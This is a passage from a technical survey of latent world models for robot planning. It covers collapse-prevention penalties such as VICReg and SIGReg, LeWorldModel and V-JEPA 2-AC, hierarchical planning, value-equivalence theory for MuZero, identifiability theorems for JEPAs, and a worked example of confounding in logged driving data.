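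In the example of the robot on a line, this removes the pull towards zero. The target keeps its own scale $\bar w$, so once the predictor has adapted to that scale, a smaller $w$ no longer reduces the error. The method changes the path that training takes, but a constant code still has a loss of zero, because both encoders then output the same constant. Maes and colleagues note that theorists understand the method poorly and that in general it does not minimise any well-defined objective. A falling loss may therefore mean better predictions or a poorer code.

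### Variance and covariance penalties

VICReg, which dates from 2021, penalises collapse directly. For a batch of latent states with $d$ components, its two penalties are, up to constant factors,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max(0,\ \gamma-\sigma_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^2$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of component $j$. The variance penalty applies whenever a component varies by less than a threshold $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, a constant code costs the one-dimensional robot a penalty of 1 and saves it only 0.01 in prediction error. The covariance penalty prevents the encoder from meeting that requirement by copying one variable, such as the clock, into every component. In VICReg's original form, a small extra network first expands the latent state to a higher dimension, where a program computes the covariances.

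PLDM uses penalties of this kind to train an encoder and an action-conditioned predictor together from raw pixels. According to Maes and colleagues, its loss has seven terms, which leaves six weights to tune, and training can be unstable. Trying every combination of five values per weight would take $5^6$, or 15,625, training runs.

Zero covariance also doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose $g$ is drawn from a standard bell curve, and a fair coin toss decides whether the latent state is $(g, g)$ or $(g, -g)$. Both components have a variance of 1 and their covariance is zero, which satisfies VICReg's penalties. But the points form an X, so knowing one component determines the magnitude of the other.

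### Frozen encoders

DINO-WM avoids the problem by training only the predictor. Its encoder is DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images, which is kept frozen so the targets cannot shrink. However, any detail of a scene that DINOv2 fails to encode stays missing, no matter how much robot data the predictor is trained on. DINOv2 also encodes each image patch by patch, and Maes and colleagues count about 200 times as many vectors per observation as in their own model, which makes planning much slower.

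### SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun argue that latent states should follow an isotropic Gaussian when their future uses are unknown. This is a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction and no dependence between directions.

The argument is simplest for a linear regression that predicts some quantity from an encoder's codes, with the usual penalty on large coefficients. Suppose two encoders record the same information with the same total variance, but only one spreads that variance evenly over all directions. If the uneven encoder records the state of the vase along a direction where the codes vary by only 0.01, the regression needs a coefficient of about 100 to read it at full scale, which the penalty discourages. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any uneven encoder there is some task on which it does worse than the even one. Even without the penalty, the coefficients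 vary more between training samples when the encoder is uneven. They extend the result to nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors, where the Gaussian is the unique optimum under some regularity conditions. Because the argument minimises the worst case over all possible tasks, an uneven code could still be better if the designer knows the task in advance.

Scale also affects planning. If a planner measures the squared distance to a goal in a space with such uneven scales, the difference between a broken vase and a whole one would add about $0.01^2$, or 0.0001, to that distance.

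Testing whether points in hundreds of dimensions follow a Gaussian distribution is hard, but there are good tests for a single list of numbers. Sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization (SIGReg) therefore picks a random direction $v$ of length 1 and replaces each latent state $z$ with the number $h = v\cdot z$, its position along that direction. It measures how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard bell curve, repeats this for many directions, and uses the average mismatch as the penalty.

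A theorem by Cramér and Wold shows that matching every projection is enough to match the whole distribution. The proof uses the characteristic function, which determines a distribution. For a random vector $z$, its value at a point $k$ is the average of $e^{ik\cdot z}$. Any $k$ is a length $t$ times a direction $v$, so $k\cdot z = t\,(v\cdot z)$, and the value at $k$ depends only on the projection onto $v$. If every projection matches its target, the characteristic function therefore matches everywhere, and so does the distribution.

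The one-dimensional test that Balestriero and LeCun recommend, the Epps–Pulley test, compares characteristic functions as well:

$$T=N\int\Big|\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{ith_j}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$

The formula subtracts the value for a standard bell curve from the sum computed from the data. Their code approximates the integral with 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5. If the encoder has collapsed and every $h_j$ is zero, the sum averages to 1 for all $t$ and the formula gives $T \approx 0.41N$, or 52 for a batch of 128. A batch drawn from a bell curve scores about 1 because of sampling noise. The test also detects the X-shaped cloud, because projecting it at 45 degrees puts half of its points exactly on zero, which doesn't happen with a bell curve.

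Balestriero and LeCun rejected two simpler kinds of test. Tests that compare moments, such as the mean, variance and skewness, can miss differences if they use only a few moments and make training unstable if they use many. Tests based on sorting the values are hard to differentiate and to spread over several processors. With Epps–Pulley, the gradient on any single projected value is bounded, and the computation grows only in proportion to the batch size.

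The theorem covers all directions, but a training step uses only a few hundred. Balestriero and LeCun prove a bound on the error between the tested directions, which is tighter with more directions and smoother distributions. They also draw new directions at every step. In one experiment, they took 100 points in 1,024 dimensions and arranged two of the coordinates into an X. With ten random directions per step, gradient descent turned the X back into a round cloud. Sixteen new directions per step could outperform a fixed set of thousands.

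LeJEPA, a method for images and similar data, combines SIGReg with a prediction loss and needs neither a second encoder nor a stop-gradient. Its training loss correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, so it is a more useful guide during training than V-JEPA's loss.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that trained networks do not reach the isotropic Gaussian that SIGReg targets. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction, but the prediction loss ties the two together, so it conflicts with SIGReg. Their alternative, PolarReg, constrains lengths and directions separately without requiring them to be independent. On ImageNet, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. SIGReg can evidently prevent collapse without reaching its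 target, but a proof that assumes exactly Gaussian latent states may not apply to networks trained in practice.

### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel applies SIGReg to a world model with actions, and its whole loss has two terms:

$$L=\lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

$Z$ contains the latent states in a batch, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Training uses no stop-gradient, so it adjusts the encoder both to make $z_t$ more useful and to make $z_{t+1}$ easier to predict. The data are recordings of camera frames and actions, without rewards. The behaviour policy that produced them has to cover the environment's dynamics well enough, but it need not be good at any task. Maes and colleagues use 1,024 random directions and find that this number hardly affects the results, so $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs tuning.

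The encoder is a small vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and uses information from all of them to represent each one. It has 12 layers and about 5 million parameters, and it turns the frame into one vector of 192 numbers. Such a network normally ends by rescaling every vector to a common size, which would prevent the vectors from following a Gaussian distribution, so a further layer maps the vector into a space without that restriction.

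The predictor is a second transformer, with six layers and about 10 million parameters. It receives the latent states of several recent frames, which lets it estimate speeds that a single frame doesn't show. At every layer, the action sets how much the network scales and shifts its internal signals, a technique called adaptive layer normalization. These adjustments start at zero, so the action has no effect at first and gains influence gradually during training. The whole model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours.

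The two terms together determine what the encoder stores in the 192 numbers. SIGReg requires every direction to vary by the same amount. A component devoted to the flickering lamp has a variance of 1 and is unpredictable, so it adds 1 to the prediction error. A component devoted to the clock adds almost nothing, so encoding the clock gives a lower loss. A vase that is whole in every recording doesn't vary, so encoding it can't help to satisfy SIGReg. Even if the vase is broken in one frame out of every thousand, 88 per cent of random batches of 128 frames contain no broken vase.

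Very simple scenes cause a different problem. If the frames differ only in the agent's two coordinates, their codes form a curved two-dimensional surface within the 192-dimensional space. Codes confined to such a surface cannot follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions, however good the encoder is.

### From passive video to robot actions

LeWorldModel learns from recordings that include the actions. Most video on the internet has no record of anyone's actions, so V-JEPA 2 trains in two stages to make use of it. In the first, the encoder and predictor fill in hidden blocks in more than a million hours of video. This produces an encoder with about a billion parameters, but the model can't yet predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm to the left.

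In the second stage, Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new predictor with 300 million parameters to produce V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). They train it on just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a tabletop robot arm by remote control. The clips last four seconds, at four frames per second, and include both failed and successful attempts. They are not labeled with what the operator was trying to do.

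Each action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper changes between one frame and the next: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The predictor takes the actions, the arm's measured positions and the encoded frames in time order, and can use only present and past inputs. Its loss is the sum of two parts. In the first, the predictor receives the true encoding of each frame and predicts the next, for 15 steps. In the second, it predicts two steps ahead using its own first prediction as input, which trains it to handle errors in its own predictions.

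The encoding of each frame is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or 360,448 in total. LeWorldModel encodes a frame in 192 numbers. The grid preserves where things are and gives the planner much more detail to compare with a goal.

The "actions" are movements that the arm actually made, which Assran and colleagues calculated afterwards from its recorded positions. If an obstacle stopped the arm, the recorded action is small, whatever the operator had commanded. The model therefore learns what the scene looks like after the arm has moved 5 cm to the left, but it cannot learn from these action labels alone whether a command to move 5 cm to the left will succeed.

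### The planning loop

V-JEPA 2-AC plans nearly the same way as LeWorldModel. It encodes a picture of the goal, rolls out sampled action sequences from the current frame, and uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to find one that ends close to the goal in latent space.

Suppose the latent state is simply the position of a robot on a line. It starts at 0, the goal is at 1.0, and the plan consists of two moves. CEM begins by drawing both moves from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first six draws might be these:

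| First move | Second move | Predicted end | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If CEM keeps the best two plans, their first moves are 0.4 and 0.6 and their second moves are 0.8 and 0.2. Both pairs average 0.5, so the next round draws each move from a distribution with mean 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.1 for the first move and 0.3 for the second. After several rounds, the planner uses the final averages as its plan. V-JEPA 2-AC executes only the first action before it encodes a new camera frame and plans again, while LeWorldModel may execute several.

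Assran and colleagues also limit each sampled action to a movement of roughly 13 cm, because larger movements are rare in the training data and the model is less reliable on them. This partly guards against model exploitation, although a sequence of small moves can still lead to states unlike those in the training data. For one reaching task, they mapped the distance to the goal over a range of horizontal moves. The distance was lowest near the correct move and varied fairly smoothly around it, which makes the search easier.

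These planners score only the final predicted state, whereas LeCun's Mode-2 adds up a cost over every predicted state. They therefore don't penalize a plan for dragging the parcel across a wet floor, as long as the final predicted state resembles the goal picture. The goal picture also has to show the arm in its intended final position, because the arm's position counts towards the distance.

The planner needs more help with long tasks. To have the robot pick up an object and put it elsewhere, Assran and colleagues divided the task into stages themselves and gave the planner a picture of the goal for each: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final scene. The planner worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

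### Planning at several time scales

LeCun proposes dividing up tasks automatically with a hierarchical JEPA, in which one JEPA is stacked on another. In his example, a driver can predict the car's exact path over the next few seconds from the movements of the steering wheel and pedals. Over half an hour, other cars and traffic lights make the path unpredictable, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. The lower level would make detailed short-term predictions, and the higher level long-term predictions about a coarser description. The higher level's "actions" are conditions for the lower level to meet, such as being at the station by nine. *VJEPA* notes that the proposal did not specify a training objective or a learning algorithm.

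*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) supplies both. Its lowest level is LeWorldModel. Each higher level has its own encoder and predictor. The encoder turns the latent state from the level below into a new one, and the predictor predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. Another network combines the actions from two lower-level steps into one "macro-action". Every level uses LeWorldModel's two-term loss, and all the levels train together, so errors in long-term prediction also adjust the lower encoders.

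Planning starts at the top. In a three-level model whose levels take steps of 5, 10 and 20 time steps, the top level looks for macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the middle level. The middle level plans two of its own steps towards that subgoal and passes its first predicted state to the lowest level, which plans the real actions. To check whether a lower level has met its subgoal, the planner passes the predicted state through the encoder of the level above:

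$$\min_{a_1,a_2}\ \big\lVert \mathrm{enc}^{(2)}\big(\hat z^{(1)}_2\big)-\hat z^{(2)}_1\big\rVert^2$$

Here the bracketed numbers are levels, and $\hat z^{(2)}_1$ is the subgoal. The robot executes ten time steps, then repeats the procedure. In a four-room maze, a two-level model plans up to 12 macro-actions, which cover 120 time steps. The lowest level alone would need 24 consecutive predictions to look that far ahead, giving errors more opportunity to compound.

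Comparing states at a higher level also changes what counts as reaching the goal. In one test environment, a four-legged robot must reach a location in a maze. The lowest level records the position of every leg, so a robot standing in the right place with its legs in a different pose appears to be some distance from the goal. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read the leg pose and the robot's position from each level. The pose became harder to recover at higher levels, while the position remained easy to recover. In the four-room maze, the higher levels likewise lost information about a distracting object that teleported at random. A three-level hierarchy raised success in the legged robot's maze from 18 to 73 per cent.

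This filtering appeared where the fastest variables changed much faster than the slowest. It hardly appeared where their rates of change differed by less than a factor of two, as in the tasks that involved moving a block or a cube. Higher levels also need longer recordings. In the block-pushing task, the episodes were so short that a three-level model could use only 58 per cent of the training transitions available to LeWorldModel, and a four-level model only 14 per cent. Performance on this task fell with three or more levels.

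H-JEPA searches for actions by gradient descent, as LeCun suggested, whereas LeWorldModel uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that H-JEPA's search took up about 97 per cent of the running time on three of four benchmarks, and that an episode could take 92 seconds on average on a fast GPU. They replaced the search with networks that propose 16 or 32 candidate plans at once, and used H-JEPA's world model to pick the best. This was 10 to 19 times faster on the three long tasks.

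Their results on the block-pushing task also point to model exploitation. Gradient descent found plans with a predicted final distance of 16.9, compared with 73.7 for the learned proposals, but it succeeded in 42 per cent of trials and the proposals in 48 per cent. Its actions also differed much more from those in the training data. Li and colleagues had trained the proposal networks partly to imitate recorded behaviour, which keeps the proposed plans closer to situations the model was trained on.

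## What can be proved about the learned state

Many different latent states can give the same low training loss. According to the theory of value equivalence, a model can suit a planner such as MuZero's and still misrepresent much of the world. Recent theory about JEPAs, by contrast, shows that under strong assumptions the best possible encoder has to recover the world's true variables.

### Value equivalence

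Planners compute values by repeating one calculation, the Bellman operator. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, it is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r+\gamma\,v(s')\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for one step and $s'$ is the next state. Repeating it from any starting function leads to the policy's true value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment if its rewards and transitions give the same answer as the true ones, for every policy in a set $\Pi$ and every function in a set $\mathcal{V}$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, extended the definition to $k$ repetitions, and then to the limit of infinitely many:

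$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi,\mathcal{V})=\{\tilde m:\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v=\mathcal{T}_\pi^k v\},\qquad \mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi)=\{\tilde m:\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\}$$

The tilde marks quantities computed with the model. Each equation must hold for all policies in $\Pi$, and the left-hand one must also hold for all functions in $\mathcal{V}$. Models in the left-hand set are order-$k$ value equivalent. Those in the right-hand set are properly value equivalent, which only requires them to give each policy its true value. This value doesn't depend on the starting function, so the definition needs only a set of policies.

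Each policy or function added to the sets gives models another test to pass, so fewer models remain. For example, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free transition probabilities. For $m$ independent policies and $j$ independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that at most $10\,(40-mj)$ of them remain free in the order-1 class. Four policies and five functions lower this bound to 200, and four policies and ten functions lower it to zero, which leaves only the true transitions. With one policy, ten functions lower it only to 300, because a policy that always takes the same action in a given state provides no information about the other three actions.

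With all policies and all functions, the order-1 class contains only the true environment, but the proper class usually still contains many models. All of them are good enough for planning, because if a model gives every deterministic policy its true value, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. This guarantee fails if the set of policies omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might give it too low a value. In the small example, there are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, or about a million.

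### What such a model may leave out

Grimm and colleagues show that if a feature of the state doesn't affect the value of any policy in the set, a properly value-equivalent model can give that feature any dynamics. In the two-room example, the lamp, the clock and the vase can all be features of this kind. A model in which the lamp never flickers and a broken vase mends itself at the next tick would still be properly value equivalent.

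The condition depends on the set of policies. The value of a policy that drives forward only when the lamp is lit depends on the lamp, so a model that correctly predicts the value of every policy has to predict the lamp too. But if the encoder omits the lamp, no policy that relies on the latent state can respond to it, and the model can ignore the lamp and still predict reward correctly.

The model may even be wrong about the door, provided the errors cancel. If a push opens the door half the time, and the resulting situation is worth 8 with the door open and 4 with it shut, the model can replace both outcomes with an invented situation worth 6, as long as that situation is worth the average of the two under every policy in the set. Grimm and colleagues found such cancelling errors in a grid of four rooms. Their model gave every policy its true value, yet it moved the agent diagonally, which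 the environment does not allow.

This freedom is useful when a model has limited capacity. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues restricted the complexity of the learned transitions and compared value-equivalent training with maximum likelihood, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible. Value-equivalent models led to better policies on three small tasks, especially when the restrictions were tight.

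### What the theory says about MuZero

MuZero trains on values, so one would expect it to move towards this class of models. *Proper Value Equivalence* makes the connection precise for a simplified loss:

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{K}(y_{t+k}-\hat v^k)^2+(r_{t+k}-\hat r^k)^2\Big]\ \ge\ \lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi\rVert^2$$

The left side contains MuZero's value and reward errors over $K$ predicted steps. The right side is the squared error of the model's own $K$-step value calculation, which is zero for a properly value-equivalent model. Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on this squared error.

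The proof uses squared errors where MuZero uses a classification loss, treats the search's value estimate as equal to the network's, and leaves out the policy target. It also assumes that the largest value error in any state is at most $g$ times the average error. With MuZero's Atari settings ($\gamma=0.997$, $n=10$, $K=5$), the constant $C$ in the proof is about 4,760 even if $g=1$, the smallest possible value. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the typical error of the five-step calculation is below 6.9 units of reward. The actual error may be far smaller, but the inequality is too loose to show that a trained model is accurate.

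A more serious limit is that $\pi$ is only one policy, the one that collected the data. The planning guarantee requires correct values for all deterministic policies, and a search is useful only if it can evaluate policies other than the current one. Grimm and colleagues suggested in 2020 that MuZero may do well because it trains on many action sequences and many functions, including the outputs of its policy network. A year later, Grimm and colleagues tested whether more policies help by storing past versions of the agent and training the model to predict their values too. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score on 57 Atari games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how inaccurately trained models evaluate unfamiliar policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still treats proper value equivalence as the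 closest theoretical match to MuZero's objective.

### What self-prediction adds

EfficientZero and the JEPAs also train the model to predict its own next latent state. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, relate this to rewards. Suppose the latent state determines the optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ of every action, and together with the action it determines the distribution of the next latent state. Then it also determines the expected reward, because

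$$r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

and both terms on the right depend only on the latent state and the action. A separate reward loss is therefore unnecessary in principle.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains why such training need not collapse. It assumes a stop-gradient on the target and a predictor that adapts much faster than the encoder. In the earlier robot example, where the encoder is $z=wx$, each update to $w$ is proportional to the average product of the position $x$ and the prediction error. Once the predictor is fully fitted, $x$ cannot linearly explain any of the remaining error, so this average is zero and $w$ keeps its starting value. For a linear encoder with several components, the same argument shows that the components keep their sizes and their angles to one another.

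Tang and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, training finds the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix. These are the features that persist longest, such as which room a robot is in. One assumption is that every transition is as likely as its reverse, which excludes a clock that only runs forwards. The analysis is also limited to linear encoders, so it explains a tendency of deep networks but proves nothing about them.

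### When a JEPA must recover the true variables

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when an encoder recovers the variables that generated its images. Let $s$ be a vector of $N$ true variables, such as joint angles. An unknown process turns $s$ into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a latent state $z=h(s)$. The goal is linear identifiability, which here means $z=Qs$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$. Each coordinate of $z$ may therefore combine several true variables, but only linearly.

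The theory makes three assumptions about the world. The variables are independent and change independently. Their overall distribution stays the same over time. And each variable's next value is some function of its present value plus noise that does not depend on that value. The main case is a Gaussian world, in which every variable follows a bell curve and drifts back towards its mean:

$$s'=\rho s+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

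where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between one observation and the next. LeJEPA, which has no actions and no predictor, makes $h(s)$ and $h(s')$ as similar as possible while SIGReg keeps the latent states Gaussian. As each component has a variance of 1, it contributes 2 minus twice its correlation over time to the loss. The encoder that minimises the loss is therefore the one whose components are most strongly correlated from one observation to the next.

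Hermite polynomials make it possible to calculate that correlation. They split any function of a Gaussian variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with no correlation between parts. The quadratic one is $s^2-1$. After one step its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[s'^2-1\mid s]=\rho^2s^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(s^2-1)$$

so it keeps a fraction $\rho^2$ of its size, whereas $s$ itself keeps a fraction $\rho$. In general, a part of degree $d$ keeps $\rho^d$. With $\rho=0.9$, this gives the following results.

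| Component | Correlation over one step | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Cubic | 0.729 | 0.542 |
| 80% linear and 20% quadratic variance | $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.81=0.882$ | 0.236 |

Any nonlinearity lowers the correlation, so the mixed component has a lower correlation than the linear one. Since the components must also be uncorrelated, the best encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection (Theorem 1). This holds however complicated the process that produces the images is, provided the encoder is flexible enough to undo it.

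Theorem 2 is a converse. Within the worlds that satisfy the three assumptions, only Gaussian variables make every optimal encoder linear. For other distributions, the most persistent function of a variable is monotonic but curved, so the encoder recovers the order of the values but distorts their spacing. Gaussian variables do not guarantee a linear encoder on their own. Klindt and colleagues describe a variable that changes sign at each step whenever it lies between −1 and 1. It stays Gaussian and satisfies all three assumptions, but the Hermite calculation no longer applies, so Theorem 1 needs linear drift as an extra assumption.

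Theorem 3 covers encoders that are only nearly optimal. If the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$ and the covariance of the latent states differs from the identity matrix by $\varepsilon$, then some rotation or reflection $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h(s)-Qs\rVert^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

For the mixed component in the table, $\delta=0.036$, so $D=0.2$ and the bound is 0.24. The actual error is 0.21, so the bound is quite tight here. With $\rho=0.99$, as in video with closely spaced frames, the same amount of bending raises the loss by only 0.004, so training has to detect a much smaller difference.

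The bound doesn't require the latent states to be exactly Gaussian, which partly addresses Das and Chaudhari's finding that the latent states of trained LeJEPA networks aren't. It still requires the true variables to be Gaussian. The Lean proof checker has verified the proofs of all four theorems, taking several standard results as given.

### From recovered variables to planning

Theorem 4 shows that if $z=Qs$, a planner working in the latent space finds the same best plan, at the same cost, as one working with the true variables, provided that the costs do not change when the whole space rotates. The squared distance to the encoding of a goal picture, which LeWorldModel uses, meets this condition because the goal rotates with everything else. A penalty on a single true variable does not meet it, so to penalise damage to the vase, a designer would first have to find the direction in the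 latent space that corresponds to that damage.

The theorem also assumes that the planner has the correct effects of actions in latent coordinates. Klindt and colleagues state that they do not prove a model learns these effects. A perfect encoder does not make the effects harder to learn (linear dynamics stay linear, for example), but the predictor still has to learn them correctly. Proving that it does would require data in which the actions vary enough to explore every direction, which connects the problem to the theory of interventions.

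Symmetry can provide a limited guarantee about the predictor's error. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) considers networks built so that rotating the scene and the action also rotates the latent state and the prediction. Rotation preserves distances, so if the world has the same symmetry, the one-step error on a rotated scene equals the error on the original. The theorem does not guarantee that this error is small; in a three-dimensional test it was 0.43, where predicting no change scores 1. An ordinary network trained without rotated examples had errors about 17 times larger in unseen orientations than in familiar ones.

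### Testing the identifiability theorems

Klindt and colleagues measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear map explains. They first scrambled simulated Gaussian variables with a known type of network and trained an encoder of the matching type to undo the scrambling. With SIGReg or VICReg, $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 variables, $R^2$ dropped to about 0.66 with batches of 256, and increasing the batch size to 1,024 restored it for SIGReg. The theorem covers all these cases, so the drop was a failure of training.

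Recovery also depended on the balance between the two losses. In a two-dimensional test, a very heavy weight on SIGReg produced latent states that were Gaussian but contained almost no information about the true variables. In a separate test that varied the shape of the true variables' distribution, linear recovery was best when that distribution was Gaussian, as Theorem 2 predicts.

The most informative experiment uses Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint, shown in 64-by-64-pixel images. One set of encoders trained on pairs of images whose joint angles followed the Gaussian world exactly. Another set trained on frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards goals. The result depends on whether the linear map predicts the latent state from the joint angles or the joint angles from the latent state.

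| Training pairs | Angles to latent state | Latent state to shoulder angle | Latent state to wrist angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\rho=0.3$ | 0.67 | 0.67 (joints combined) | |
| Gaussian, $\rho=0.99$ | 0.95 | 0.95 (joints combined) | |
| Trajectories, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Trajectories, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trajectories, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

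On trajectories, predicting the latent state from the joint angles gives an $R^2$ of at most 0.50, so the latent state is far from a linear copy of the angles. Predicting both angles from the latent state gives an $R^2$ of about 0.8, which on its own would make the encoder look much better. When frames are one step apart, the two images in each pair are almost identical, and a linear map can recover hardly anything about the wrist from the latent state.

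The trajectories break several assumptions, so the fall from 0.95 to 0.50 cannot be attributed to non-Gaussian angles alone. The shoulder can turn past a full circle, and a single image cannot show how many turns it has made. The joints also change at different rates. Klindt and colleagues find that the theory still holds in this case only if the fastest variable changes less than twice as fast as the slowest. Between images eight frames apart, the shoulder angle has a correlation of 0.992 and the wrist angle 0.982. If both were Gaussian, the square of the shoulder angle would have a correlation of 0.984, slightly higher than the wrist angle's. Every encoder was tested on images with Gaussian joint angles, so the encoders trained on trajectories also faced a distribution shift.

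To test planning, Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines in the latent space between 30 pairs of start and goal images and found the joint angles that matched the points along each line. The encoder trained on Gaussian pairs gave paths about as short as those planned in the true joint angles, while the one trained on trajectories gave longer paths. The experiment tests the geometry of the latent space rather than model-based control, because no learned predictor chose any actions.

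Photographs allow only an indirect test because nobody knows their true variables. Linear probes for nine labelled factors, such as aspects of an object's appearance, averaged 67.7 per cent accuracy with LeJEPA and 58.9 per cent with DINO, an older method trained on the same images.

### How far the assumptions reach

The two-room world violates several of the assumptions. A door is more likely to be open when the robot is near it, so the door's state and the robot's position are not independent. A vase that breaks stays broken, so the distribution of its state changes over time, and a variable whose only values are "whole" and "broken" is not Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues argue that the variables that matter for a task often combine many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian. This is plausible for some quantities, but not for the state of a switch or a lock.

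LeWorldModel also differs from the learner in the theorems in two ways. First, it has 192 latent components, while the theorems assume exactly as many components as true variables. In simulations with eight true variables, an encoder with too few components kept some variables nearly intact and dropped most of the others, while adding components beyond eight did not improve recovery. Second, LeWorldModel trains a predictor, which could learn to undo a nonlinear distortion in the encoder, so that the distortion no longer raises the loss. In the same eight-variable setting, adding a nonlinear predictor only changed $R^2$ from 0.989 to 0.988, but no theorem rules the problem out.

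These theorems all describe an optimum computed from unlimited data. They don't establish how many recordings an encoder needs or whether gradient descent will reach the optimum. In the experiments, recovery often appeared suddenly after hundreds or thousands of steps without progress. Theorem 3 bounds the error from a measured loss, but only if the world is Gaussian and $\rho$ is known. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, because a policy that pursues goals visits only a narrow range of states.

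## Causal structure and the data needed to learn it

Klindt and colleagues leave open whether the predictor learns what actions do. A model can fit unlimited recordings perfectly and still get this wrong, because recordings show which actions people took in which circumstances, and people usually have reasons for their actions.

### A driver on icy roads

Suppose there is ice on half of a driver's trips. She sees it and slows down on 90 per cent of icy trips, but on only 10 per cent of dry ones. The car skids only on ice, with a probability of 0.4 if it is going fast and 0.2 if it is going slowly. A thousand trips would, on average, produce these logs:

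| Road | Speed | Trips | Skids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | Slow | 450 | 90 |
| Icy | Fast | 50 | 20 |
| Dry | Slow | 50 | 0 |
| Dry | Fast | 450 | 0 |

The car skidded on 90 of the 500 slow trips, a rate of 0.18, and on 20 of the 500 fast ones, or 0.04, so skids were more than four times as frequent on slow trips. But if someone fixed the speed in advance, regardless of road conditions, half of the trips would still be icy, and the skid rates would be $0.5\times0.2=0.10$ for slow driving and $0.5\times0.4=0.20$ for fast driving.

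Both calculations average over the two kinds of road, but with different weights:

$$P(\text{skid}\mid\text{slow})=\sum_{\text{road}}P(\text{skid}\mid\text{slow},\text{road})\,P(\text{road}\mid\text{slow})$$

$$P(\text{skid}\mid do(\text{slow}))=\sum_{\text{road}}P(\text{skid}\mid\text{slow},\text{road})\,P(\text{road})$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks an intervention. Ninety per cent of the slow trips in the logs were icy, because the driver slowed down for ice. If an intervention sets the speed, ice no longer affects it. A causal model writes the joint probability as a product with one factor per variable, which is the variable's probability given its direct causes. An intervention deletes the factor for the variable it sets. Here the factors are $P(\text{ice})$, $P(\text{speed}\mid\text{ice})$ and $P(\text{skid}\mid\text{ice},\text{speed})$, and fixing the speed deletes $P(\text{speed}\mid\text{ice})$.

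Ice is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. If the logs record it, they are enough to calculate how slow driving affects skidding. Without the "road" column, no number of trips is enough, because a world with no ice, in which slow driving itself causes skids, could produce the same log.

### When a latent model inherits the error

If the latent state records the ice, the predictor can learn the correct skid rate for each speed on each road. If not, it learns the average rates in the logs, 0.18 for slow driving and 0.04 for fast driving. A planner set to avoid skids then drives fast, predicting skids on 4 per cent of trips, but skids on 20 per cent. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) describes this failure in latent world models. When a hidden cause affects both the behaviour policy and the scene, a model can fit the logs by relying on the wrong variable, and its prediction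 error does not reveal the mistake.

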